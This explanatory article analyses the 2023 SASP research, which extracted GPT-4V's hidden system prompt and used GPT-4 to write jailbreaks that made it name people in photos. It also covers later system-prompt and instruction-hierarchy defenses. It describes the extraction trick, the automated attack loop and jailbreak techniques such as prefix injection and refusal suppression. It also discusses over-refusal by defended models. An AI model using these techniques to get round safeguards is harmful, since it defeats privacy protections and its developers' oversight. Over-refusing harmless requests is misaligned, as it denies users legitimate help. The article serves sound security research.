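# SASP: the 2023 jailbreak of GPT-4V through its own system prompt

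## GPT-4V and its refusal to name people, autumn 2023

SASP (Self-Adversarial Attack via System Prompt) is a method for getting GPT-4V, the 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text, to name people in photographs, which OpenAI had built it to refuse to do. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) first got GPT-4V to disclose its system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. They then had GPT-4 rework those instructions into requests that got around the refusal. With English requests, the automated method produced a name, right or wrong, for 59% of the test photographs, and for 99% after the researchers edited the requests by hand. They also tested system prompts as a defense on LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and found that a well-written one could greatly reduce the number of names,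 though not in every configuration.

### The model and its instructions

GPT-4V was a multimodal language model, which means it accepted images as well as text. Its training ended in 2022, according to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word across a large body of text and images, mostly from the internet. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the outputs that human trainers prefer. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023 without the image feature. On 25 September, it announced in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) that paying ChatGPT customers would get the feature within two weeks.

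ChatGPT users see only their own messages and the replies, but the model also receives a system prompt, which the application's developer places before the first message. It might give the assistant's role, the date, the tools available and the kinds of request to decline. The text the user types is called the user prompt. Both reach the model as text in the same input, and it is trained to treat the system prompt as standing instructions and the user prompt as the current request. Developers usually keep the system prompt hidden. When users asked for it outright, GPT-4V tended to decline or to deny knowing of one, which Wu and colleagues attributed to RLHF.

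A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. Refusals that come from safety training fail in different ways from those that come from instructions.

Safety training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Trainers collect risky requests, mark a refusal as the right answer, and train until the model is likely to refuse anything similar. For GPT-4V, OpenAI took text requests for illicit help, replaced the most harmful phrases with pictures, and varied the system messages so that the model would still refuse under different instructions. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in internal tests. The model keeps its trained refusals in any application, but the training can fail on harmful requests that don't look much like its examples.

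A system prompt can set what a model refuses without changing its weights. *Default with Image*, dated 20 October 2023, is an anonymous copy of what looks like ChatGPT's system prompt for conversations with images. Its content policy allows the model to identify cartoon characters but no real person, however famous. It also lists traits the model must not infer from someone's appearance. Under a short checklist that follows, the model must refuse with one fixed sentence and add nothing if the image shows a real person and the user wants to know who it is. A company can change such rules in minutes, without retraining. But they work only as long as the model gives them priority over the user's request, and because they are ordinary text in the model's input, the model can repeat them to a user who finds the right way to ask.

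OpenAI also had a safeguard outside the model, which ran uploaded images through text-recognition software and scored any writing it found with OpenAI's moderation tools. This had no effect on a photograph of a face with no text in it.

### Why OpenAI did not want names

GPT-4V could recognize famous faces. *The Dawn of LMMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of an early version, demonstrated celebrity recognition. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in July 2023 that the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. Deccan Herald's reprint of the story, *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, reported that the model recognized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the company's other staff. Agarwal did not find the ability surprising in a model trained on images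 and text from the internet. OpenAI then had to decide whether to let people use it.

Privacy was the most obvious objection to naming people, and some laws supported it. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric information, which includes faceprints. Clearview AI, which built a search engine for faces from photographs scraped from the web, showed the legal risk. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under the Illinois law in 2020, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop offering its technology to individual customers anywhere in the United States, as Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* recounts. Recognizing a few thousand celebrities is far more limited than searching Clearview's claimed 30 billion images, but other chatbot companies were cautious too. In July 2023, The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want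 GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that Google's Bard deleted uploaded pictures of people and that Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred them.

The model could also be wrong. Agarwal warned that it might make up a name for someone on the verge of fame, or confuse one technology executive with another. Such errors may affect some groups more than others. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* noted that OpenAI cited studies in which facial recognition systems performed differently by race, and that OpenAI had found gender and age bias in CLIP, its own earlier vision model. Bias seems a stronger reason for refusing to guess someone's character or job than for refusing to name a film star, but OpenAI was cautious about both.

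Blind people had the strongest case against the refusal. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind users with sighted volunteers, had been testing GPT-4V since March 2023, and by September its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 image descriptions a day. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand and an early tester, had used the model to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Then the app stopped telling him anything about faces. He thought a blind person should have the same information as a sighted one.

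Be My Eyes sided with its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), posted a week before the system card, calling the loss of facial descriptions frustrating. But it explicitly asked only for descriptions, not for identification, whose legal problems would take longer to resolve. OpenAI took much the same position. It was working on ways for the app to describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped one day to let blind users identify people too. It also listed as an open question whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing. OpenAI therefore regarded the rule that SASP broke as provisional, and a celebrity's name is a fairly mild thing to extract from a model. It is a convenient test, though, because anyone can check whether the model gave a name and whether the name was right.

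### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI listed three kinds of request about people in images that GPT-4V refuses:

- **Identity:** who a person is, or whether two pictures show the same person.
- **Sensitive traits:** age or race, for example.
- **Ungrounded inferences:** conclusions that neither the image nor the text supports, such as what job a woman has or which of several people is more dangerous.

OpenAI reported that in internal tests it could steer GPT-4V to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people, and could steer its accuracy at identifying them to 0%. The tests used photographs from public collections of celebrities and members of Congress, and photographs of OpenAI employees to represent private individuals.

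OpenAI defined its accuracy tests as multiple choice with five options, so a model that guessed every answer would get about 20% right. The 0% score therefore comes from the refusals and is no evidence that the model failed to recognize anyone. If it answered fewer than 2% of the questions and guessed on those, it would score below 0.4% overall, which rounds to zero. The accuracy score adds little to the refusal rate, and the underlying ability remains available to anyone who gets past the refusal.

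OpenAI also left out details an attacker would want to know, including the number of photographs and the wording of the requests. It reported its jailbreak tests separately, and those mostly concerned known text jailbreaks turned into screenshots. It did not explain how it steered the model, and the extra training data it described was for illicit advice and ungrounded inferences. It also did not specify whether the identification tests ran with ChatGPT's system prompt in place, so the 98% could describe the trained model alone or with written instructions added.

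*An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology (2023), found that GPT-4V refused inconsistently when ordinary questions about pictures mentioned gender, race or age. It refused 10 of 20 questions that mentioned gender, 4 of 11 that mentioned race and 4 of 25 that mentioned age. It refused a question about which side of a photo a male person was on, but answered the same question about a female pedestrian. The samples are tiny, and none of the questions asked for a name. But the results suggest that small changes of wording could determine whether the model refused, so a search for wordings that avoid refusal might succeed.

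### Attacks on multimodal models before SASP

Most published attacks on multimodal models altered the pixels of an image. A digital image is a long list of numbers, and an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which tiny change to each number makes a forbidden output more likely, apply the changes, and repeat. The result can look like the original picture to a person. Text is harder to attack this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

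Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found that a single altered image could make a safety-trained model comply with a wide range of harmful instructions. Wu and colleagues cite two other examples of this approach, a study of Google's Bard by Yinpeng Dong and others and *Image Hijacks* by Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023). The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces*, by Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), is somewhat easier to mount because it needs access only to the vision encoder, the component that converts a picture into a form the language model can use. The altered image carries the harmful content, and the accompanying text can be innocuous.

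All this is hard to use against a closed product. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4V's weights, so outsiders could send inputs and read outputs but could not calculate anything from the model's internals. The remaining option was to make an image that worked against another model and hope that it also worked against GPT-4V.

A cruder method was to write instructions in the picture. Willison (2023) collected several working examples in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, published on 14 October 2023. One used lettering too faint for a person to notice, and another sent a summary of the user's conversation to an outside server. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, these attacks target a user who uploads a picture without knowing what is in it.

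Researchers had gone further in automating attacks on text-only models. Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that jailbroke open models, then tried them on closed ones. Others, including Gelei Deng's group and Jiahao Yu's, used language models to write the attacks. Yiming Zhang and Daphne Ippolito had measured how often attempts to extract system prompts succeeded.

Wu and colleagues saw a gap between these two bodies of work. Attacks on multimodal models concentrated on images, and few people had studied text attacks on them or the hidden instructions as a weakness. That seems a fair description of the academic literature, but less so of what people were already doing with ChatGPT. Hobbyists were collecting its system prompts on GitHub, and the authors credit one such collection for part of their extraction technique. Wu and colleagues went further by using the extracted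 prompt to build a jailbreak and counting how often it worked.

### Dates, and whose prompt it was

The GPT-4V system card came out on 25 September 2023. According to a footnote in the SASP paper, all the experiments took place before 20 October, less than four weeks later. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 15 November.

The paper describes its target as the "GPT-4V API". An API (application programming interface) lets developers' programs send requests to a model, but in October 2023 the general public had no API that accepted images. OpenAI opened image input to developers on 6 November, after the experiments had ended (*New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023). Writing at about that time, Zhou, Cao and colleagues reported that the API was unavailable and that they had to run every test by hand through the ChatGPT website (*Exploring Recommendation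 Capabilities of GPT-4V(ision)*, 2023).

The system prompt that Wu and colleagues extracted was probably ChatGPT's, though this is an inference, since they specify only "the official OpenAI platform". Developers who use an API normally write the system prompt themselves, so there would be little to steal. Wu and colleagues could get the complete prompt only when the conversation included an image, as one would expect if ChatGPT loaded special instructions for images. The safety system prompt in their appendix also matches the policy in *Default with Image* almost word for word.

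The main reason for doubt is that the authors could conceivably have had early access to GPT-4V, which OpenAI gave to more than a thousand outside testers over the summer in what it called a developer alpha. Their citation for the API does not settle the question, because it points to a general OpenAI page that they last consulted in February 2023, before GPT-4 was public.

If the prompt was ChatGPT's, GPT-4V had a written instruction not to name anyone, in addition to its training, when it was attacked. The success rates would then apply only to that product as it stood in October 2023. A developer who called the model through the API a month later, with a different system prompt or none, would have been using a different configuration.

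## How SASP worked and what it achieved

Wu and colleagues built SASP in three stages: they extracted the system prompt, used an automated loop to write and revise jailbreaks, and then edited the jailbreaks by hand.

### Extracting the system prompt

The extraction prompt exploited the fact that language models continue text. It combined an unfinished dialogue, a request to complete it, and an arbitrary picture to extract GPT-4V's full system prompt.

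Wu and colleagues reported a 72% success rate and called it a significant improvement on earlier work by Zhang and Ippolito. They did not report how many times they tried or what counted as a success, so the comparison is hard to interpret. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, a later version of that earlier work, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave known prompts to 11 models and counted how many they could recover. They recovered 63.3% of the prompts from GPT-4 when every sentence had to match exactly and 86.0% when 90% of the prompt had to appear in the right order, so SASP's 72% falls between the two.

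The tests were also quite different. Zhang and colleagues used hundreds of prompts, and for each they sent 15 different queries to GPT-4 before choosing the best guess. Wu and colleagues were trying to extract one prompt from one product. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates can show which attack is better only if they measure comparable things. They liken comparing mismatched rates to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

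A model can also invent a plausible system prompt, and someone attacking a real product usually has no original to check it against. Zhang and colleagues therefore extracted each prompt in several ways and trusted text that stayed consistent across attempts. Wu and colleagues describe no such check. The best evidence that their text was real is that the policy in their appendix closely matches *Default with Image*, provided they did not copy the policy from a public collection.

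### Writing and revising the jailbreaks

The second stage was a loop:

1. The researchers give the extracted system prompt to the red-teaming model and ask it to look for weaknesses.
2. They ask it to write a jailbreak based on that analysis.
3. They send the jailbreak to the target model.
4. If the target refuses, they show the refusal to the red-teaming model, ask for a stronger version, and try again.

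The loop ends when a jailbreak works or the attempts run out. The experiments allowed two attempts. The red-teaming model's weights never change, so it learns about the target only from the text of the conversation. Later researchers trained the attacker as well. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to produce new attacks through self-play.

Reading the rules can help an attacker find exceptions to exploit, such as the one for cartoon characters in *Default with Image*. Wu and colleagues' published examples of jailbreaks include fictional pretexts that would make a photograph seem to fall under this exception. An attacker who had never seen the policy could come up with the same idea, but would probably need more guesses.

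In the third stage, the researchers edited the jailbreaks themselves, guided by GPT-4's analysis. They list four techniques:

- **Prefix injection** tells the model to begin its answer in an agreeable way, after which a refusal is an unlikely continuation.
- **Refusal suppression** prohibits the words that refusals usually contain.
- **Hypothetical scenarios** give the model an elaborate situation to reason about. The authors believe that this distracts it from its system prompt.
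- **Emotional appeals** give the user a sympathetic reason for asking.

Wu and colleagues did not test the techniques one at a time, so their results don't show which of them mattered most.

### The face recognition test

The main test used 100 photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. The University of Central Florida's *CelebA* dataset page lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about 20 each. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 100 photographs or whether each showed a different person. Most of the people must have been fairly well known, since GPT-4V eventually named 95 of the 100 correctly.

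The researchers compared four kinds of request in English, Chinese and Thai:

- a direct question about who the person was
- a baseline attack, which added prefix injection and refusal suppression to the direct question
- jailbreaks from the automated loop
- the same kind of jailbreak with manual changes

They sorted each response into one of four categories: a correct name, a wrong name, a plain refusal, or anything else. If *C*, *W* and *R* are the numbers of correct names, wrong names and refusals among *n* images, the three measures are:

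- Attack success rate: ASR = (*C* + *W*) / *n*
- Recognition success rate: RSR = *C* / *n*
- Defense success rate: DSR = *R* / *n*

A response that describes the person vaguely without naming them counts toward none of these. ASR and DSR can therefore total less than 100%, and the last column of the table shows the remainder.

| Language | Request | ASR | RSR | DSR | Neither name nor refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
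| English | Direct | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| English | Baseline attack | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| English | SASP | 59% | 52% | 36% | 5% |
| English | SASP with manual changes | 99% | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Chinese | Direct | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chinese | Baseline attack | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chinese | SASP | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Chinese | SASP with manual changes | 82% | 65% | 7% | 11% |
| Thai | Direct | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
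| Thai | Baseline attack | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Thai | SASP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Thai | SASP with manual changes | 54% | 31% | 16% | 30% |

With the English SASP jailbreaks, GPT-4V named someone in 59 of the 100 photographs, 52 correctly and 7 incorrectly. It refused 36 times, and in the other 5 cases it neither gave a name nor plainly refused. When asked directly, it refused all 100 times, in line with the rate of more than 98% that OpenAI had claimed.

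The 59% is a rough estimate. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* independent images is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.59 × 0.41/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 49% to 69%, still far enough above zero that chance cannot explain the difference from the baseline. But the calculation assumes that the photographs are independent, which is doubtful if several show the same person. It also leaves out the variation between jailbreaks, and Wu and colleagues do not report how many they used on the 100 photographs.

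The procedure could have favored the jailbreaks. GPT-4V often refused as soon as it received a photograph of a real person, whatever text came with it, so the researchers uploaded the photograph alone and sent the jailbreak in the next message. They do not specify whether they did the same for the direct questions and the baseline attack. If they didn't, some of the difference in results may come from the order of the messages.

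### Chinese and Thai

Translation weakened the jailbreaks. The manually strengthened ones fell from 99% in English to 82% in Chinese and 54% in Thai. The automated ones produced five names in Chinese, all incorrect, and none in Thai, because they depended heavily on English wording that translation did not preserve. Wu and colleagues conclude that their jailbreaks remained largely effective in translation, which is generous even for the manually strengthened ones and wrong for the automated ones.

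Accuracy also fell. With manual changes, 96% of the names GPT-4V gave in English were right, compared with 79% in Chinese and 57% in Thai. The authors attribute this to the model's uneven ability across languages. If they used the same photographs for each language, the faces were no harder to recognize, so the problem probably arose in getting from a face to a written name. For example, GPT-4V may have seen few of these names in Thai script. Spelling could also have made some correct answers look wrong, and the authors don't describe how they graded names in other scripts.

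### Did the extracted prompt matter?

Wu and colleagues tested whether the loop needed the system prompt by withholding it from the red-teaming model. In this ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what changes, the loop produced no working jailbreak within two steps.

This is the paper's most direct evidence that the system prompt helped, but it could be anything from weak to very strong because the authors do not report how many attempts they made. If the full method found a jailbreak within two steps 39% of the time, one of the figures they give, and removing the prompt made no difference, five attempts would all fail about 8% of the time, and ten less than 1%.

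The ablation also concerned a different task, in which a jailbreak succeeded if it got GPT-4V to make at least one sensitive inference about a person, such as a guess about their politics, wealth or mental state. The authors did not test whether the red-teaming model needed the system prompt to get names.

Jailbreaking GPT-4V without the system prompt may still have been possible, despite the result of zero. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Can Large Language Models Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4V?* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 1,200 jailbreaks without being shown a system prompt, and 54 (4.5%) worked on their first test. At that rate, 20 tries would all fail about 40% of the time. The follow-up seems to have used the developer API, where GPT-4V may not have had ChatGPT's written rules, so jailbreaking it could have been easier.

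### Why use a model against itself?

Wu and colleagues gave two reasons for having a model attack itself, which contain three separate hypotheses:

- Material from a model's own system prompt manipulates it more easily than ordinary user prompts do.
- A model is able to jailbreak itself.
- A model understands its own safety training better than other models do, which makes it a good attacker.

The experiments support the idea that a model can jailbreak itself, as long as GPT-4 and GPT-4V count as the same model. The paper is inconsistent about which one did the red-teaming, with the abstract naming GPT-4 and the conclusion and part of the methods section naming GPT-4V. The difference may only be in the labels, since GPT-4V was a version of GPT-4. But if the two had different safety training, GPT-4 attacking GPT-4V would not strictly be a model jailbreaking itself.

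The ablation partly tests the idea that system prompt material is especially effective. It suggests that knowing the rules helps an attacker get around them. The paper's stronger hypothesis is that GPT-4V is particularly easy to manipulate with text derived from its own instructions. Giving the red-teaming model the same rules in different words could have separated the two explanations.

"Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts" did not test the hypothesis about self-knowledge. A test would have required giving the same system prompt to a different model, such as Anthropic's Claude 2, and comparing the two models' jailbreaks. There is some reason to doubt the hypothesis, since the red-teaming model learned the rules from text that any other model could have read.

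GPT-4's general ability may explain its success against GPT-4V better than any special insight into its own training. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. GPT-4 was one of the most capable models of 2023, and it was about as capable as its target because the two were nearly the same model. This evidence is indirect, though, because the study used only open models as attackers.

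### The comparison missing from the 99% result

The manual changes raised the English success rate from 59% to 99%, but Wu and colleagues never tried all of them without the extracted prompt. Someone experienced in jailbreaking could write an elaborate scenario and add the other techniques without having read GPT-4V's instructions. Testing that approach would have shown whether the first two stages were necessary. Without that test, the 99% is good evidence that GPT-4V was vulnerable, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability came from the leaked prompt.

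The baseline attack comes closest to this comparison. It used prefix injection and refusal suppression without the extracted prompt, and got no names. But it also left out the hypothetical scenario and the emotional appeal, which may account for most of SASP's success.

The paper is also unclear about what the manual changes were. The methods section lists four techniques and describes using them all at once, but the example that follows appears to contain only three, with no obvious emotional appeal. The results section mentions only prefix injection and refusal suppression, but it introduces them with the word "including", so they are probably just examples. If they were the only changes, the baseline would be almost exactly the missing comparison, because the same additions got no names with a direct question and 99 with a SASP jailbreak. That would be much better evidence for SASP.

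In Thai, the automated jailbreaks got no names and the manually edited ones got 54, which suggests that the manual work mattered a lot. But the edited jailbreaks built on the automated ones, so the two may have worked only in combination.

### Figures that disagree

The abstract and conclusion give the best success rate as 98.7%, while the introduction and the results table give 99%. A single trial on each of 100 photographs can produce only whole percentages, so 98.7% must come from another calculation. Three trials per photograph would fit, since 296 successes in 300 trials is 98.7%, but the paper mentions no repeated trials. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

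The paper also reports an average success rate of 63% for the automated jailbreaks, while the table gives 59%. The 63% appears in the part about sensitive inferences, so it probably measures how often GPT-4V made such an inference. Both figures would then be correct but describe different tasks.

The figures for the loop are harder to reconcile. In the methods section, SASP finds a working jailbreak within two steps about 39% of the time. In the results section, the success rate is 12% after one step and rises to 27% after two. Since 12 and 27 add up to 39, the results section probably describes the 27% badly, and 12% of attempts succeeded at the first step and another 27% at the second.

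The choice affects the paper's claim that feedback from the target's refusals made the loop more effective. An attacker who tried twice, with a 12% chance each time, would succeed about 23% of the time. If the true rate after two steps was 27%, feedback added very little. If it was 39%, then out of every 100 attempts, 88 failed at first and 27 of those succeeded on the second try. That is a 31% success rate, well above the original 12%, and would be decent evidence that feedback helped if the number of attempts was large.

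On either reading, most attempts failed to produce a working jailbreak within two steps. The 59% in the table presumably covers only jailbreaks that had already worked, so it overstates the chance that a fresh run of SASP would get a name from a given photograph. An attacker could tolerate those failures, because a jailbreak that worked once could be tried on any number of other photographs.

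## System prompts as a defense

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether written instructions could stop a model from naming people. They switched from GPT-4V to LLaVA-1.5, which they could run themselves with any system prompt. They tested the 7B and 13B versions, which have about 7 and 13 billion weights, and ran each with its weights stored in 4 bits and in 8 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory but makes the weights less exact.

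The researchers showed each version 170 photographs from celebrity collections and asked it to name the people or infer sensitive traits. They compared LLaVA's default system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, with a safety system prompt. The safety prompt was the policy that closely matches ChatGPT's, which bans identifying real people and includes a fixed refusal sentence. People graded the answers.

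### Naming people

The table gives the share of photographs for which LLaVA named someone (ASR) or plainly refused (DSR). "Recall" means the researchers first asked the model about its content policy.

| Model | Precision | System prompt | ASR, direct | ASR, recall | DSR, direct | DSR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4-bit | Default | 57.6% | 18.2% | 0% | 8.2% |
| 7B | 8-bit | Default | 76.5% | 15.3% | 0% | 6.5% |
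| 13B | 4-bit | Default | 44.7% | 15.3% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 13B | 8-bit | Default | 67.1% | 32.9% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 7B | 4-bit | Safety | 35.3% | 12.9% | 0% | 38.8% |
| 7B | 8-bit | Safety | 63.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 85.9% |
| 13B | 4-bit | Safety | 4.1% | 17.0% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
| 13B | 8-bit | Safety | 8.2% | 11.8% | 84.7% | 88.8% |

The safety prompt worked well on the larger model. It cut ASR from 44.7% to 4.1% at 4 bits and from 67.1% to 8.2% at 8 bits, and most answers became plain refusals. The smaller model never refused a direct request. Its ASR fell from 57.6% to 35.3% at 4 bits, but only from 76.5% to 63.5% at 8 bits.

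Wu and colleagues call this last case "forgetting" and describe the outputs as no less harmful than without the safety prompt. This slightly overstates the harm, since a fall from 130 names to 108 is unlikely to be chance. The smaller model may have been worse at applying a long list of rules. Low precision does not explain the failure, because the 8-bit version followed the policy less well than the 4-bit one.

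The figures contain one small error. The recall results in the last row correspond to 20 names and 151 refusals, which makes 171 answers for 170 photographs.

Results for sensitive traits followed a similar pattern. On the 4-bit 13B model, the safety prompt cut guesses about people's finances from 97% of cases to 0%, and guesses about their mental state from 97% to 11%. On the 4-bit 7B model, guesses about finances fell from 93% to 38%, but guesses about personality type fell only from 97% to 93%.

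### Asking about the policy first

Wu and colleagues proposed the recall method to counter forgetting. The model answers a question about its content policy before it receives the risky request. Its answer becomes part of the conversation, so the rules appear just before the request as well as at the beginning.

In the forgetting case, recall cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 63.5% to 1.8%, the lowest ASR in the table, and raised refusals from 0% to 85.9%. The 7B model could evidently apply the policy once it was mentioned.

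On the 13B model at 4 bits, recall raised the ASR from 4.1% to 17.0%, or from 7 photographs to 29, and lowered refusals from 91.8% to 58.2%. The paper's summary states that recall does not notably improve outputs that are already harmless, but omits that the number of names quadrupled. Perhaps the model restated the policy loosely and then followed its own looser version, but the model's answers are unpublished. The smaller rise at 8 bits, from 8.2% to 11.8%, could be chance.

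Recall also worked when the system prompt contained no policy. With the default prompt, the 7B model at 8 bits gave a name 15.3% of the time, down from 76.5%, yet it refused only 6.5% of the time. In the remaining 78% of cases, it neither gave a name nor plainly refused. So recall did more than remind the model of a written policy. The question may have prompted LLaVA to make up a policy and then answer more cautiously, or any extra exchange may have distracted it from the task. Asking an unrelated question first would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report no such test.

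An attacker has no reason to ask the question, so a developer would have to insert it automatically. The developer would also have to hide the answer, because it would reveal the model's policy, which is what SASP starts from.

### Only direct requests

The experiment's main limit is that it tested LLaVA only with direct requests. GPT-4V had already refused all such requests and gave names only after a SASP jailbreak. Wu and colleagues did not test the safety prompt against SASP jailbreaks or on GPT-4V.

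The hand-edited jailbreaks give some indirect evidence of how such a test would have gone, since they succeeded even though GPT-4V probably already had nearly the same policy in its instructions. A policy that stops plain questions may therefore do little against someone trying to get around it.

LLaVA-1.5 was also easy to improve. With its default prompt, it never refused a direct request for a name. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks from four public collections succeeded against the model's two sizes between 53% and 89% of the time. A safety prompt could add much less to a model that already has strong safety training.

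Wu and colleagues did not measure needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The policy allows a model to identify cartoon characters, for example, but they did not check whether LLaVA still would.

### Later safety prompts

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar defense, reminding ChatGPT to behave responsibly whenever it receives a request. Their work was on text, but researchers soon also applied safety prompts to multimodal models.

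The best-known example is *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which is designed to counter attacks that put a harmful request inside a picture and pair it with harmless text. Its fixed version adds the same handwritten prompt to every input. The prompt tells the model to check the picture and the request, refuse in set words if either is harmful, and otherwise answer normally.

In the adaptive version, a second language model rewrites the prompt whenever an attack succeeds, which builds up a pool of prompts for different kinds of harm. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar attack in the pool and adds its prompt. If no attack is similar enough, it adds no prompt.

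The table shows results on one of the two attack collections, along with scores on MM-Vet, a test of harmless questions about images.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Fixed prompt | Adaptive prompt | MM-Vet, no defense | Fixed prompt | Adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 36.8 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | 83.6% | 16.1% | 1.4% | 50.0 | 45.9 | 51.0 |
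| MiniGPT-v2 | 65.8% | 0% | 0% | 14.8 | 1.4 | 13.9 |

The fixed prompt stopped every attack on MiniGPT-v2, but it also made the model nearly useless. The adaptive version preserved most of the model's usefulness because it left harmless requests alone, but it was weaker against unfamiliar harms. With a pool built only from common harms such as fraud and hate speech, 27.4% of attacks involving legal, financial, political and similar topics succeeded, compared with 16.8% when the pool covered everything.

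Small changes in wording had large effects. When Wang and colleagues kept the fixed prompt's ban but removed the prescribed refusal wording, attack success on LLaVA rose from 24.4% to 64.6%. When they instead removed the instruction to proceed with safe requests, CogVLM's score on harmless questions fell from 45.9 to 14.3. The policy Wu and colleagues tested contains similar versions of both instructions, which may partly explain why it worked on the 13B model.

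Another comparison, *MMJ-Bench* (2024), also found AdaShield effective. On LLaVA-1.5, the fixed prompt cut attack success from 27% to 1.5%, and the adaptive one cut it to 0.6%. Wang and colleagues had measured 75.8% success without a defense on attacks from the same collection. The gap between the undefended rates suggests that the two groups sampled the attacks or judged the answers quite differently, so the reductions are more informative than the absolute rates.

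AdaShield's main measure can mislead because it counts an attack as stopped if the answer contains a phrase such as an apology, and the defense prompt tells the model to apologize. When Guo and colleagues instructed models to answer every question and then apologize, measured attack success fell to nearly zero, although the models had not been told to withhold anything. A second check of AdaShield by a GPT model also found large reductions, so its effect was not just an artifact of the main measure. The hand-graded naming test on LLaVA avoids the problem, since a name followed by an apology still counts as a name.

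Guo and colleagues also gave protected models harmless requests, such as describing a safe picture. They found high refusal rates, both with AdaShield's fixed prompt and in models retrained for safety. They argue that much of the apparent success of these defenses comes from excessive caution.

*The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found a problem similar to forgetting, in which multimodal models under attack often begin a harmful answer and recognize the danger only later in the text. Its defense checks the model's internal state at intervals during the answer and inserts a reminder if the text seems to be turning harmful. The reminder consists of learned numbers instead of words, so the defense needs access to the model's internals. The paper reports that the defense significantly reduced attack success while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. Unlike the recall method,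 it acts during the answer and only when a detector triggers it, which should limit needless refusals.

Safety prompts still don't reliably stop strong attacks. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (CVPR 2026), Wang, He and colleagues found that the best safety prompt stopped simpler attacks almost entirely but was only partly effective against the strongest.

### Training models to rank instructions

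In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often treated system prompts and user messages as equally important. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over text from tools such as web searches.

They used two kinds of training examples. In the first, the researchers split a request, such as one for a Spanish poem of a certain length, into compatible instructions at different levels, and the model learned to follow them all. In the second, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher-level one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

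Training improved robustness by up to 63%, with the largest gain against system prompt extraction. Describing the ranking in a system prompt worked far less well than training, although adding the prompt to the trained model sometimes helped further.

Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained none. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had internalized the hierarchy. But in these tests they placed the jailbreaks in the system message, where the hierarchy would give them the highest priority. Something else must explain at least part of the gain, perhaps a general tendency to resist text that looks like an attack.

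The training's side effects fit that explanation. The trained model followed compatible instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but it did worse on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks and refused more innocent questions about its system prompt. The researchers expected little effect in ordinary use because they had designed both of those tests to provoke needless refusals.

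OpenAI later used the method in its products. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes three levels, with system messages ranked above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. When instructions conflicted, o3 did about as well as the earlier o1 model, and the smaller o4-mini did slightly worse. On a separate test of harmless requests that touch on safety topics, o3 complied 84% of the time, o4-mini 81% and o1 86%. These figures reflect all of the models' safety training, so they do not isolate the hierarchy's effect on compliance.

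*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

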